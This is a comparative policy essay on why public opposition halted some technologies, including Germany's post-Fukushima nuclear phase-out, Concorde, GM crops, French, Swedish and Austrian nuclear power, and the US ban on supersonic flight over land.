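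Thirteen days later Baden-Württemberg, the state where the farmers had occupied Wyhl, held an election. Despite the moratorium, the Christian Democrats lost power in a state that Kroh and Schupp (2011), in *Alliance '90/The Greens at the Crossroads*, describe as their stronghold. The Greens and Social Democrats won enough seats to govern together, and Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to head a German state government.

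Two commissions advised the government that spring. The Reactor Safety Commission, a technical body, concluded that German reactors were at least as safe as Fukushima Daiichi and that the same sequence of events was virtually impossible in Germany. Goebel and colleagues report this conclusion but elsewhere call the commission's outlook "rather negative", and the commission did recommend improvements, especially to older plants. The Ethics Commission, which Merkel's government had appointed to consider nuclear power's place in society, recommended phasing it out within a decade.

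The government announced a bill on 30 May that cancelled the extension, closed the eight reactors for good and gave the other nine fixed closing dates, the last of them in 2022. The Bundestag passed it on 30 June with 513 of 600 votes.

Schreurs (2012) argues in *The politics of phase-out* that Germany's decision to close its reactors built on earlier decisions to support renewable electricity, save energy and move away from nuclear power. Many people abroad, however, thought the Germans had panicked. A Forbes.com headline asked whether the decision was "Insane—or Just Plain Stupid," according to *German nuclear exit delivers economic, environmental benefits* (2012), a news item about the special issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that included Schreurs's article.

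### What Fukushima did to German opinion

By 14 March, 71% of Germans favoured a complete phase-out. Support was only nine percentage points higher than in the previous August, when the government was about to extend the reactors' operating lives, so the overall level of support can't explain why the government changed course.

The surveys that Meyer and Schoen analysed show a bigger change underneath. The average position fell from about −1 to below −2, and the Christian Democrats' supporters moved further than any other group, from mildly for nuclear power to mildly against it. The Greens' supporters hardly moved, since they were already close to the end of the scale. In separate telephone surveys, the share who wanted to go on using nuclear power fell from as much as 40% in 2009 and 2010 to around 10%. (The later surveys offered a third answer, closing the reactors as fast as possible,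 so the figures aren't strictly comparable.)

The opposition now included many people who normally voted for the government. Meyer and Schoen estimated what might have happened if the government had kept its policy. They compared the position that people had attributed to the Christian Democrats in 2010 with voters' own positions after Fukushima. The party's supporters would have been almost four points away from it on average. Meyer and Schoen conclude that changing course won the governing parties no new votes but prevented considerable losses.

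This is plausible, but it assumes that people are less likely to vote for a party the further its position on nuclear power is from their own, and that the party could not have persuaded its supporters to change their minds. The online respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample, and only 300 of those surveyed in March answered the questions on nuclear power. There is stronger evidence for the explanation of why the government won nobody over. In May 2011, 72% of people did not find its change of heart credible. About 60% of Christian Democratic supporters did, compared with roughly 12% of opposition supporters.

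Goebel and colleagues could better isolate the effect of the accident. They used a panel study that interviews about 20,000 Germans every year, and 10,089 people had answered in both 2010 and 2011. About half of them happened to be interviewed before 11 March 2011 and half after. People interviewed later in the year might differ from those interviewed earlier, so the researchers compared how much each group had changed since 2010. For example, if concern about the environment had risen seven points in the later group and one point in the earlier group, they would have attributed six points to Fukushima.

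They found that the accident increased the share of Germans who were "very concerned" about environmental protection by about 20%. On average about 30% of people gave this answer, so the rise was around six percentage points. The share who sympathised with the Greens rose by 1.7 points. More people also described themselves as very averse to risk, but the accident had no clear effect on how satisfied people were with their lives.

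The researchers looked for the same effects in Switzerland and Britain, where life satisfaction also did not change significantly. The Swiss became more concerned about the environment, but their survey covered this only from September 2011, six months after the accident, and the British survey didn't cover it. Support for green parties rose nationally in Germany, but in Switzerland and Britain it rose only among people living near a reactor. News of the same accident reached all three countries, so the difference probably has something to do with what Germans already thought and whom they could vote for.

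German concern fell after the government announced the phase-out, by about as much as it had risen. Goebel and colleagues attribute much of the fall to the policy and point out that Germans were still searching online for information about renewable energy more than they had before the accident. But concern had started to fall about six weeks after Fukushima, well before the announcement, so some of it would probably have faded without the policy. If so, it mattered that state elections were only weeks away when the accident happened.

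### Trigger and cause

A **trigger** is an event that determines when a decision happens. The decision's **causes** are the conditions that made it likely once something set it off. A lit match starts a fire in a dry forest but not in a wet one, so the difference in rainfall explains why one burns and the other doesn't.

The Fukushima accident clearly triggered the closures. The government had extended the reactors' lives only months before, and nothing else that happened in March 2011 would have made it shut eight of them within days.

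An accident alone was not enough to make Germany close its reactors. Chernobyl was nearer than Fukushima and released more radioactive material, and Germans were more worried about the environment just before it than just before Fukushima. Yet Germany's Christian Democratic government kept its reactors running after 1986 and kept opening new ones until the end of the decade. By 2011, the Social Democrats had opposed nuclear power for 25 years, the Greens had spent seven years in national government, the power companies had already agreed to a phase-out once, and renewable energy had become a realistic substitute.

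Campaigners can claim some of the credit for each of these changes except perhaps the last. Hockenos (2011), in *Germany’s nuclear endgame*, attributes the decision to the lasting strength of a movement that had campaigned for nearly forty years. Winter also gives the movement a central role, especially its alliance of left-wing academics and conservative farmers, who could put pressure on different parties. But he doubts that Germany would have given up nuclear power without the two accidents. (Winter had worked as a lawyer in nuclear cases, and describes himself as a "participant observer".)

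Without Fukushima, the extension would very likely have survived until at least the next national election, due in 2013. The Social Democrats and Greens might have repealed it if they had won, but the Christian Democrats stayed in power until 2021.

### Why Merkel changed course

The simplest explanation is the one Merkel gave, that Fukushima had changed her mind about the risks. She reasoned that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could not prevent such an accident, Germany had to question nuclear power fundamentally.

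Merkel's point that experts can overlook a danger was stronger than the critics of "panic politics" allowed. German regulators had assumed that the worst accident, a meltdown with a leak from the reactor's containment, would happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. If all of the world's roughly 435 reactors had met that standard, such an accident would have happened less than once every 2,300 years or so. Fukushima came 25 years after Chernobyl. Germans could blame Chernobyl on Soviet engineering, but a disaster in Japan was harder to explain away. Merkel's point applied even though Germany doesn't have tsunamis, because German experts might have overlooked a different danger.

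The government ordered the reactors to stop three days after the tsunami, before any commission had examined the risk. It had also just debated the safety of the same reactors at length. Winter thinks the governing parties feared drastic losses in the coming state elections, and Meyer and Schoen's findings about those parties' supporters suggest the fear was justified. But a party that benefits from a decision didn't necessarily make it for that reason.

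Fear of losing the Baden-Württemberg election doesn't fully explain the decision. The Christian Democrats had lost the state by the end of May, and a government that only wanted to get past the election could have let the moratorium run out in June. The Greens remained an electoral threat, though, and were still doing very well in national polls in September, according to Kroh and Schupp.

Schreurs's account of earlier decisions suggests a third explanation, that Merkel was returning to a policy the country had already settled on. This explains the content of the 2011 law better than the other accounts do. The law's final closing date was within about a year of the one implied by the 2002 law, and even the 2010 extension had kept the ban on new reactors. But *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games* (Schneider, 2025) treats 2011 as a key shift in policy, which is also reasonable,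 because the eight oldest reactors closed abruptly and the government abandoned a law only months old. The third explanation also doesn't show why Merkel departed from the settled policy in autumn 2010 and restored it in spring 2011.

Records of what Merkel and her advisers discussed between 11 and 14 March would be better evidence than any public statement of which account is right. If they asked engineers about backup generators before looking at polls, that would support a real change of mind, whereas talks with party officials about the Baden-Württemberg election would support the electoral account. Drafts of the law could show whether officials wrote it by updating the 2002 phase-out.

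On the available evidence, fear of losing votes best explains the speed of the moratorium, and the earlier phase-out explains most of what the law contained. Merkel may well also have changed her mind about nuclear power. People often find an argument more convincing when it is convenient, and she might not have known how much each consideration influenced her.

Public opposition probably mattered whatever Merkel's reason was. Without decades of it, the Christian Democrats would have had no Green party to fear and Merkel would have had no earlier phase-out to return to. The movement could be left out of the explanation only if she simply reconsidered the risk, but leaders in several other countries saw the same accident and kept their reactors.

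### How an entrenched technology came to an end

Germany is the hardest of the four cases to reconcile with the six conditions because its reactors were so entrenched. In 2010 they produced more than a fifth of the country's electricity and belonged to four of its largest energy companies.

Germany's reactors were less entrenched than they had been, however. The country had not finished a new one since 1989, and nuclear power's share of electricity had fallen by more than a quarter between 1999 and 2010. The opposition had contributed to this, as protesters had prevented some new plants and the 2002 law had ruled out any more. Opponents who can't get rid of a technology may still be able to stop it from growing, which makes it easier to get rid of later.

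Winter argues that politicians could follow public opinion because Germany would still have enough electricity and the power companies would survive. The Ethics Commission judged that renewable energy could gradually replace the reactors at an acceptable price. Winter calls this judgement bold, given how uncertain such forecasts are. But even in 2011, with eight reactors closed for most of the year, Germany exported 56 terawatt-hours of electricity and imported 50. The power companies could invest in wind and solar power, which the government subsidised.

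Neither European nor international law obliged Germany to use nuclear power, so it could stop while France, next door, carried on.

The government also gave the industry time. The 2002 law let owners run each reactor for about 32 years, so they had a long time to earn back what they had spent. The 2011 law was harsher, and the companies later won some compensation. But it still let nine reactors run for another four to eleven years, so very few workers or customers had to adjust suddenly.

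A new government or a crisis can undo a slow phase-out before it is complete. This happened in 2010, and it nearly happened again in 2022. The last three reactors, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, were due to close that December, but after Russia invaded Ukraine and cut its gas deliveries to Germany, parliament let them run through the winter. They closed on 15 April 2023, three and a half months late and 48 years after the farmers walked onto the site at Wyhl.

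## Where similar opposition failed, and what differed

While Congress was ending the American supersonic airliner program, Britain and France were test-flying theirs. France built dozens of reactors while Austria left its only one idle, and American farmers planted the genetically modified crops that European supermarkets refused. Opponents in all these countries had much the same objections, so the objections alone can't explain why some opponents lost.

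### Necessary, sufficient and contributing conditions

A **necessary condition** must be present for the outcome to happen. A **sufficient condition** always brings about the outcome. A **contributing condition** makes the outcome more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient. A ticket is necessary for boarding a plane but not sufficient, because the airline may cancel the flight. Leaving home early is a contributing condition because it makes boarding more likely, though some people who leave early still get stuck in traffic.

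A single counterexample can refute the claim that a condition is necessary or sufficient for an outcome, but not the claim that it contributes to the outcome, which allows exceptions.

When countries faced the same technology, differences in the technology can't explain why their outcomes differed. Supersonic airliners were noisy on both sides of the Atlantic, so noise alone can't explain why only the Americans stopped. But two countries always differ in several ways, so comparing them can rule out some explanations but can't single out the right one.

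### A treaty with no way out

Britain was funding research on a supersonic airliner by the late 1950s. According to American Heritage, Britain tried hard to share the cost with the United States, which preferred to develop a faster plane of its own. In November 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde under a treaty with no withdrawal clause. A new British government wanted to cancel the plane in 1964, but its lawyers warned that France could take Britain to the International Court of Justice, and the government continued the project.

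The British Parliament voted on public spending every year, as Congress did, but refusing money for Concorde would have meant breaking a treaty with France and perhaps paying it damages. This made the annual vote much less useful to Concorde's opponents than to opponents of the American SST, who only had to win a majority in one chamber.

They also had less support. In Britain, Richard Wiggs's Anti-Concorde Project made many of the same arguments as Shurcliff in America, but the plane was never a major election issue in either country. By 1970 Concorde provided more than ten times as many jobs as Boeing's SST work in Seattle.

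Rivalry better explains why Britain and France started Concorde than why they continued it. They hoped to sell a supersonic airliner before the Americans could. After March 1971 they had no Western competitor to lose the market to, but they still spent five more years getting Concorde into service.

Concorde's opponents still got part of what they wanted. Sixteen airlines had once held options on 74 Concordes, but only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, bought any. American Heritage puts the number built at 16. The other airlines declined mainly for economic reasons, since Concorde carried only about 100 passengers and used more fuel than a Boeing 747, which could carry up to 452. The sonic boom made things worse by confining supersonic flight to the oceans. The airlines' refusal kept Concorde from spreading, which counts as a halt, but it came after the governments had spent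 billions. Protesters in New York also kept Concorde out of Kennedy airport until late 1977, but that delay came too late to explain why Pan American and TWA had dropped their options in 1973.

### American soya, American wheat

The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods*, an essay from the mid-2010s, reports that the United States had about 1.4 times as much cropland as the European Union but almost 600 times as much land planted with GM crops. The share of cropland planted with GM crops was therefore more than 400 times as high in the United States.

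Americans were not especially keen on GM food. In a Time magazine poll of January 1999, 81% wanted compulsory labels. But that August only 33% knew that supermarkets were selling GM food, and fewer than 3% knew about GM soya, so most people could not act on their opinion. Unlike the EU, the American regulator required a label only if the food itself posed a safety problem.

American opponents also had fewer decisions to influence. In 1986 the federal government decided that existing laws were adequate for GM crops and divided their regulation among three agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency had wanted special procedures for assessing the risks, but officials settled the dispute in meetings closed to the public. The other two agencies, responsible for food and agriculture, actively promoted the crops. No American body worked like the EU's Council of Ministers, where five governments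 could prevent a majority.

American opposition grew in 1999, after researchers at Cornell University reported that maize with a built-in insecticide could kill the caterpillars of monarch butterflies. By then more than half of the American soya crop and a third of the maize were GM. Greenpeace and the European retailers had objected in 1996, when the first GM soya arrived. The American campaign may have started late because the crops were hard to notice, and as a result it faced farmers who had already switched.

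The New Atlantis gives a cultural explanation for the difference. It argues that Europeans see farmland as a home to look after, while Americans inherited the pioneers' view of it as wilderness to conquer. It also points to practical differences. American farms averaged 434 acres and European farms 35. To protect the soil, farmers in the dry central states had stopped ploughing and relied more on weedkillers, so a crop that survives weedkiller suited them.

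The practical differences probably made American farmers keener on GM seed. The cultural explanation is less convincing, because attitudes that took centuries to form don't explain why British and Greek opinion changed within three years, or why Spain grew most of Europe's GM maize. It also can't explain differences between crops within the United States, where, as the New Atlantis notes, wheat and oats were almost entirely free of GM varieties. Monsanto stopped selling GM potatoes in 2001, after McDonald's and other large buyers turned against them. It gave up its GM wheat in 2004, when important foreign buyers were expected to refuse it.

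Refusal by buyers also worked in the United States when a few large customers could easily tell what they were buying. People can still recognise a potato when they eat it, while most soya goes into animal feed and processed food. Opposition to GM soya and maize was not prominent and did not start early, and elites did not openly disagree about the crops.

### France, where the opposition was strong

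Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* compares 18 industrialised democracies before Chernobyl and identifies the French anti-nuclear movement as the first in Europe to grow large. In 1971, about 15,000 people rallied against a planned reactor. In 1974, after the oil crisis, the government announced a huge nuclear programme, and protesters occupied building sites and sometimes damaged equipment. In July 1977, between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched on Malville, the site of a fast breeder reactor. They fought with the police, and one protester died.

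The French government hardly changed its plans. Opponents went to court over more than fourteen planned nuclear plants between 1975 and 1981, and nearly always lost. France had no nuclear energy law that set out safety principles, so judges could do little more than check whether officials had followed procedure. When one court ruled for the opponents, a higher court overturned the ruling within months.

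*Peoples' movements and protests*, a history written from the movement's side, blames the national organisers of the Malville march for letting each participant decide whether to use violence. Local people refused to support the march, and the movement never regained their confidence. This may well have weakened the French movement, but German protesters also fought the police in those years, at Brokdorf and Grohnde, and their movement survived. The French government had already decided to speed up its nuclear programme before the violence of 1977.

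Kolb argues that the French movement failed because politicians were united. The Socialists, the large party closest to the movement, disagreed among themselves about nuclear power. But in public the parties argued mostly about who should own the industry and take the profits, which fitted their usual dispute over capital and labour. Voters who opposed reactors had no major party to choose. After winning the presidency in 1981, the Socialist François Mitterrand cancelled the plant planned at Plogoff in Brittany, where local resistance was fierce, but his government cut the rest of the programme only slightly. Kolb attributes even that cut to an expected electricity surplus. By the end of the 1980s, France got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors.

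German courts were more useful to opponents, partly because of the law and partly because politicians disagreed. German law required reactor builders to take every precaution that science and technology allowed, so judges could examine safety itself. But Kolb reports that courts unanimously rejected anti-nuclear lawsuits while the political parties still agreed on nuclear power, and began to contradict one another after 1975, when that agreement was breaking down. In 1977 courts suspended construction at four sites. When the authorities claimed that building the Brokdorf reactor at once was in the public interest, the court asked how it could know what the public interest was when politicians disagreed about it.

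### Sweden, where the politicians were divided

Sweden's politicians disagreed about nuclear power at least as much as Austria's. The Centre Party opposed it and won the prime ministership in 1976 in coalition with two parties that supported it. The coalition broke up over the issue in 1978, and the Centre Party left office. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the Social Democrats agreed to a referendum.

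On 23 March 1980, Swedes voted on three options for nuclear power, all of which included phasing it out eventually. Two of them allowed up to twelve reactors, including those still under construction, to run for their working lives. Together these two won 58% of the vote, with 18.9% for the conservative version and 39.1% for the one backed by the Social Democrats and Liberals. The third option, which would have closed the six running reactors within ten years and opened no more, won 38.7%.

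Sweden's parliament set 2010 as the final date for nuclear power, but the country finished all twelve reactors by 1985, closed the first only in 1999, and still runs six. The vote did gain the opponents something, since the power companies had hoped in the early 1970s for about twice as many reactors as were built. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* lists Sweden, Germany and Switzerland among the countries where opponents could use official channels to delay nuclear expansion.

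The main difference from Austria was that Sweden already relied on nuclear power. Reactors supplied about a quarter of its electricity, which it would have had to replace. Zwentendorf had never supplied any, so Austrians could keep it shut without losing any of their existing electricity supply. Swedes also had more reason to be afraid, because the accident in Pennsylvania happened between the two votes. If fear had been the main influence, Sweden should have voted more strongly against nuclear power than Austria did.

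Germany shows that entrenchment can be overcome, but its reactors were older than Sweden's had been. By 2011 Germany had not finished a new reactor for 22 years, and wind and solar power were growing. Swedish opponents were asking their country to give up reactors it had just built or was still building, when the alternatives to nuclear power were mostly oil, coal and saving energy.

### Kitschelt's two dimensions

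The best-known theory of why the movements had different results comes from the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. A **political opportunity structure** is the set of features of a political system that make it easier or harder for outsiders to change policy. Kitschelt looked at two of its dimensions:

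- **Openness** is how easily new demands get into the political system. It is greater when there are more parties, when parliament can make policy independently of the government, and when new groups can get a hearing and a share in compromises.
- **Capacity** is how well the state can carry out what it has decided. It is greater when power is centralised, when the government has influence over industry, and when courts rarely interfere.

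Openness should affect how people protest. Opponents in an open system will work through parties, hearings and elections, while those in a closed system are more likely to occupy building sites. Capacity should affect the outcome. A state with high capacity can push a programme through or change course, while one with low capacity may be unable to do either.

Each of the four countries had a different combination of political openness and government capacity to carry out policy. Sweden was open and had high capacity, so opponents could work through the parties and the government could adopt a new policy. The United States was open but had low capacity, so opponents won hearings and stricter procedures, and the nuclear programme stalled without anyone deciding to end it. France was closed and had high capacity, and the government carried on despite large protests. West Germany was closed but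 had low capacity, so protesters turned to confrontation, while courts and state governments slowed construction.

Kitschelt points out that opponents can win without persuading the government, because delay may be enough. He warned against overrating the courts, because by 1986 no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. But Kolb cites a 1981 estimate that German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, and would have cost 6.1 if court orders and changing safety rules had not caused delays. So even lawsuits that eventually failed could help make reactors a bad investment.

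The theory also does better than the simpler explanation that France's government protected nuclear power so firmly because the country's domestic energy industry was weak. Kitschelt argued that West Germany and Sweden also had comparatively weak energy industries, yet both retreated from their nuclear plans.

But with four countries and four combinations, the theory has only one example of each. Anything else peculiar to France would explain the French result equally well. A fair test needs a country that Kitschelt did not study, and Austria is a good one.

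Bayer uses Kitschelt's criteria to class Austria as closed, because two parties dominated politics, parliament had little influence on the government, and new groups had no place in the bargaining between unions and employers. Bayer also cites a historian's view that a few people held all the power to decide about Zwentendorf, which suggests high capacity. Austria should have resembled France, but it stopped its reactor after a campaign that Kolb rates as only moderately strong.

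Austrian opponents could not call a binding vote themselves, so the referendum doesn't show that the country was open, though a defender of the theory could argue that it does. The opponents got the vote because the two big parties, which had both agreed to build the plant, later disagreed about it. Austria's institutions had not changed in the meantime, so the split between the parties gave opponents a chance to influence the decision that the institutions had not.

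Kolb calls the Austrian result "sort of an accident", and the margin was small enough for luck to have decided the vote. But luck doesn't explain why Austria held a vote at all, and Kitschelt's theory has trouble explaining that too.

### What eighteen countries add

Kolb tested several explanations together. For each of the 18 countries, he calculated the share of planned reactors that the authorities or companies had cancelled or closed early, excluding closures for purely technical or economic reasons. This measures opponents' success better than comparing how much nuclear power countries had. Swiss reactors supplied 37% of the country's electricity and Canadian reactors only 12%, but Swiss opponents had prevented a far larger share of what was planned.

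Kolb then checked whether countries that ranked higher on factors such as elite conflict also tended to lose a larger share of their reactors. Elite conflict correlated most strongly with the outcome, followed by public opinion. Opponents also did better in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where they were trying to keep nuclear power out rather than get rid of it. Institutional openness made no significant difference across all 18 countries, but did among the 14 that already had nuclear programmes. Kolb suggests that governments with little invested gave up to avoid a fight, while opponents elsewhere had to obstruct a policy they couldn't change, which is easier in an open system.

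The size of the movement had no significant effect. Kolb's own address was at a German foundation that supports protest movements, so he was probably hoping for a different result. *A Boolean Analysis of Movement Impact on Nuclear Energy Policy* (2010) goes further and proposes that large protests may make a major change less likely. That is possible, but governments that gave in early may also have kept movements small by leaving people with little to protest about. Norway, for example, had no site occupations because there were no sites to occupy.

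These results support both divided elites and low entrenchment as explanations, but they can't separate the two effects, because the four countries without reactors also had more divided politicians and more hostile publics. The results also depend on Kolb's judgement of which cancellations were due to protest and how open each political system was. For example, he classes Sweden as relatively closed, although Kitschelt treats it as open.

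### Protest with and without allies

Most of this evidence compares countries with one another. In *Social Protest and Policy Change* (2004), the sociologist Marco Giugni instead followed the United States, Italy and Switzerland over time to see whether policy changed after environmental, anti-nuclear and peace protests increased. Researchers recorded the protests reported between 1975 and 1999 in one major newspaper from each country (the New York Times, Corriere della Sera and Neue Zürcher Zeitung).

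Giugni compared three ways protest might work, using time-series analysis, which looks for a relationship between changes in one quantity and later changes in another. Protest might change policy directly. It might first win over politicians or the public, who then change policy. Or it might work only when there are also political allies and favourable public opinion.

The evidence favoured the last of these. *Useless Protest?* (Giugni, 2007), a later article on the United States from 1977 to 1995, concluded that movements by themselves have "little, if any, impact on public policy". To have an effect, they needed protest, support from political allies and favourable public opinion at the same time. The type of issue mattered too, and the 2004 study found these combined effects for movements that did not threaten people in power too seriously.

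This agrees with the comparisons between countries. French protesters had neither allies in a united major party nor public opinion on their side. Austrian opponents had the People's Party as an ally for at least a few months, and almost exactly half the voters supported them.

The findings on nuclear power deserve less weight, though. Kolb objects that the 2004 study measured policy by the amount of nuclear power produced, which leaves out reactors that companies planned but never built. Reactors also take years to build, so production can keep rising long after opponents have won. American nuclear output more than doubled between 1977 and 1995, even though American companies ordered no new reactors after 1978, so a study based on output would find that protest had failed in those years.

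Another American study was more favourable to protest. Jon Agnone, a sociology student, analysed 406 pro-environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994 and found that protest was more effective than working inside the system, according to the University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004). The two findings are compatible if protest helps to pass laws but seldom makes a government give up something it badly wants. Many environmental laws require politicians to give up far less than abandoning a nuclear programme would.

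Neither study can fully separate the effects of protest from those of the circumstances around it. A review of Giugni's book points out that the events that prompt protests also change public opinion and pressure politicians. After Chernobyl, for example, governments might have changed their plans even if nobody had protested.

### The six conditions side by side

The table shows whether each condition held when the main decisions were made. "Partly" means the condition held only weakly, or the evidence is mixed.

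| Case | Outcome | Decision point | Salient opposition | Divided elites | Substitute | Low entrenchment | Weak rivalry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American SST, 1971 | Halt | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Nuclear power in Austria, 1978 | Halt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| GM crops in the EU, from 1998 | Halt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
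| Nuclear power in Germany, 2011 | Reversal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Concorde, 1962–1976 | Built, few sold | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Nuclear power in France, 1974–1981 | Went ahead | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Nuclear power in Sweden, 1980 | Partial phase-out | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| GM crops in the United States, 1996–2000 | Went ahead | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |

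Several of these entries are open to argument. Opposition to the SST gets only "Partly" because, although senators received angry letters, nobody has shown that many people changed their vote over the plane. Germany's parties were nearly unanimous by June 2011, but they had been divided for the previous 25 years. American GM crops had low entrenchment in 1996, but not by the time opposition grew. France had few reactors in 1974 and many by 1981.

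The SST is the hardest case to rate for weak rivalry. Two foreign competitors were already flying, which suggests "No", but neither had proved profitable. A rating of "No" would mean that weak rivalry is not necessary for a halt. If the rating is "Partly", weak rivalry may still be necessary, though France and Sweden show that it is not sufficient.

Germany shows that low entrenchment is not necessary for stopping a technology in general. It could still be necessary for a halt, because Germany's case was a reversal, which by definition begins with a technology in wide use. Sweden suggests that entrenchment makes stopping much harder even when the public is engaged and politicians disagree, and Kolb's four countries without reactors point the same way. Low entrenchment is best treated as a contributing condition, and probably a powerful one. Weak rivalry may also contribute, but these cases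 provide little evidence for that.

A substitute was available in all four cases where the technology stopped, so one may be necessary. But it was not enough, because opposition failed against Concorde, which ordinary jets could replace, and against GM seed in America, which ordinary seed could replace. The French case is harder to judge because France had little oil or gas of its own. Kolb found no significant relationship between dependence on imported energy and the number of reactors that opponents prevented, so import dependence alone is unlikely to explain the French result.

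Divided elites are the condition most likely to be necessary. Elites were divided in all four cases but not in France or the United States, and Kolb found the same pattern in a much larger group of countries. But divided elites were not enough in Sweden, and in Switzerland's 1979 vote they were not enough even when combined with a decision point and salient opposition.

Salient opposition also appears at least partly in all four cases, as we would expect, because they are famous as examples of the public stopping a technology. At most, such opposition is necessary for the public to get its way, which is almost true by definition.

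The decision point separates the four successes from the four failures perfectly, which is suspicious because everyone who rates these cases already knows how they ended, and a decision that opponents failed to influence looks less important afterwards. If Parliament had refused to pay for Concorde in 1968, the British budget would probably be a famous decision point now. European supermarkets also dropped GM ingredients without an official decision forcing them to. A decision point may be necessary when a government has to stop a technology, but it isn't when buyers can refuse it.

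With so few cases, some conditions can easily look necessary by chance. Suppose none of the six matters, and each is present in 70% of disputes over technology, independently of the others. The chance that a particular condition appears in all four successes is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The chance that at least one of the six does so is about 81%. The conditions are also correlated in practice. Countries with little invested in a technology tend to have politicians who feel free to disagree about it, so even a few dozen more cases might not show which of the two matters more.

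## How long the halts lasted and what they cost

A halt is **durable** if it holds when opinion, prices or governments change. A halt that nobody has tried to undo might be durable, but we can't tell. Austria's ban on nuclear power has survived a serious attempt to reopen the question, but for decades there were hardly any airliners that could have broken the American ban on supersonic flight over land.

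**Displacement** means that the activity moves to another place, firm or form instead of ending, as when a data centre refused in one county is built in the next. Even a durable halt can displace the activity. Suppose a country bans fur farms for fifty years, but its shops sell just as many fur coats as before, made from imported fur. The ban would satisfy people who objected to the smell of the farms, but it would do nothing for people who objected to killing animals for fur. How much displacement matters therefore depends on what the opponents objected to.

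### Austria: a reactor kept ready for seven years

Austria's parliament passed its ban in December 1978 as an ordinary law, so a simple majority could have repealed it. But Bayer found that within weeks of the vote, both big parties told parliament that only another referendum could reopen the question. The Social Democrats later added that parliament should call one only by a two-thirds majority, which neither party could reach alone.

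The plant's owners hoped it could still open. According to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*, 200 employees kept the reactor ready to start until 1985. The owners' hope was reasonable because public support for the plant was growing, and the unions had led a fairly successful petition for nuclear power in 1980.

The serious attempt came under Fred Sinowatz, the Social Democrat who succeeded Kreisky as chancellor. On 21 March 1985 the lower house voted on whether to hold a new referendum. The Social Democrats had proposed a free vote so that supporters of the plant in the People's Party could vote yes without their party changing its position, but the People's Party voted no as a bloc. The motion received 91 votes to 90, about 30 short of the two-thirds it needed. During the debate, thirteen months before the Chernobyl reactor exploded, a Social Democratic deputy argued that more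 than 350 reactors were running around the world without a catastrophe.

Bayer suspects that leading figures in the People's Party feared a deal would look like a victory for the Social Democrats, whereas without one both parties would come out about equally badly. The ban survived its hardest test because of the same party rivalry that had led to the referendum.

The owners agreed on a "secret liquidation" in March 1985, before Chernobyl, and then began selling the fuel rods and other parts, according to the plant's website, NPP Zwentendorf. Chernobyl ended the remaining political support for the reactor. The website puts the total cost, including maintenance and liquidation, at 14 billion schillings (€1.02 billion), or roughly €135 for each person in the country. The plant later supplied spare parts to German reactors of the same design, which were among the eight that Germany closed in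 2011.

In 1999 parliament unanimously passed a constitutional law that bans nuclear weapons and nuclear power stations. Repealing it would take a two-thirds majority, which protects the ban against a later reversal. But by 1999 the ban had already lasted twenty years and all the parties opposed nuclear power, so the law can't explain why it had lasted that long.

To replace part of the missing electricity, the utilities built a coal-fired power station at Dürnrohr, close to the idle reactor, and burned coal there until 2019. Austria has imported more electricity than it exported in most years since the early 2000s, some of it from Czech and German reactors. Since 2015 Austrian suppliers have had to show certificates of origin for all the electricity they sell to consumers, and nuclear power has disappeared from their official figures. But companies can trade the certificates separately from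 the electricity, so electricity from foreign reactors still enters the Austrian grid.

Austria produced no nuclear waste from power generation, as some Austrians had wanted. Those who feared an accident gained less, because the Czech reactors at Temelín, which started up in 2000, are within about 60 kilometres of the border.

### Supersonic flight: from a speed limit to a noise limit

In 1971 Congress refused to pay for one supersonic airliner, but other companies could still build them with their own money. The more lasting obstacle came in 1973, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission.

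The ban was meant to prevent sonic booms, not to limit speed itself. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers in 1973 could not identify a level of boom that people would accept, and that the technology for controlling booms was too limited, so the agency prohibited supersonic flight altogether. The agency already expected that planes might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. Maharishi's *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) traces the ban to surveys in which people worried about the noise. The two explanations are consistent, since the FAA would have had no reason to look for an acceptable level of boom if people hadn't minded it.

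The ban has lasted 53 years, but for most of that time there was little pressure to lift it. Concorde could fly at supersonic speed over the Atlantic, and nobody was close to selling a successor. In 1990 the FAA proposed noise limits for new supersonic aircraft around airports, but withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research.

The serious challenge began on 6 June 2025, when President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) gives the deadline as 3 December 2025. The FAA signed its proposal on 30 June 2026, almost seven months late, and invited comments until 17 August. A president can't repeal a regulation by order alone, because the agency has to publish a replacement, give its reasons and consider objections. The House of Representatives passed a bill with the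 same aim in March 2026, and it was waiting in the Senate at the end of June, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026).

The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the sonic boom of 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground. The booms in the Oklahoma City tests averaged about twelve times that. Boeing's airliner, which Americans rejected in 1971, would still be illegal over land because its boom at cruising speed would have been about eighteen times the limit.

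A plane can meet the limit by flying only a little faster than sound. Sound travels at about 295 metres per second in the cold air at cruising height and about 340 in the warmer air near the ground. As a shock wave descends, its lower part speeds up and the wave bends upwards. If the plane's speed over the ground is below 340 metres per second, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground. Engineers call this Mach cutoff. In still air, it allows a plane to fly about 15% faster than sound travels at cruising height, whereas Boeing's plane was meant to fly at almost three times the speed of sound.

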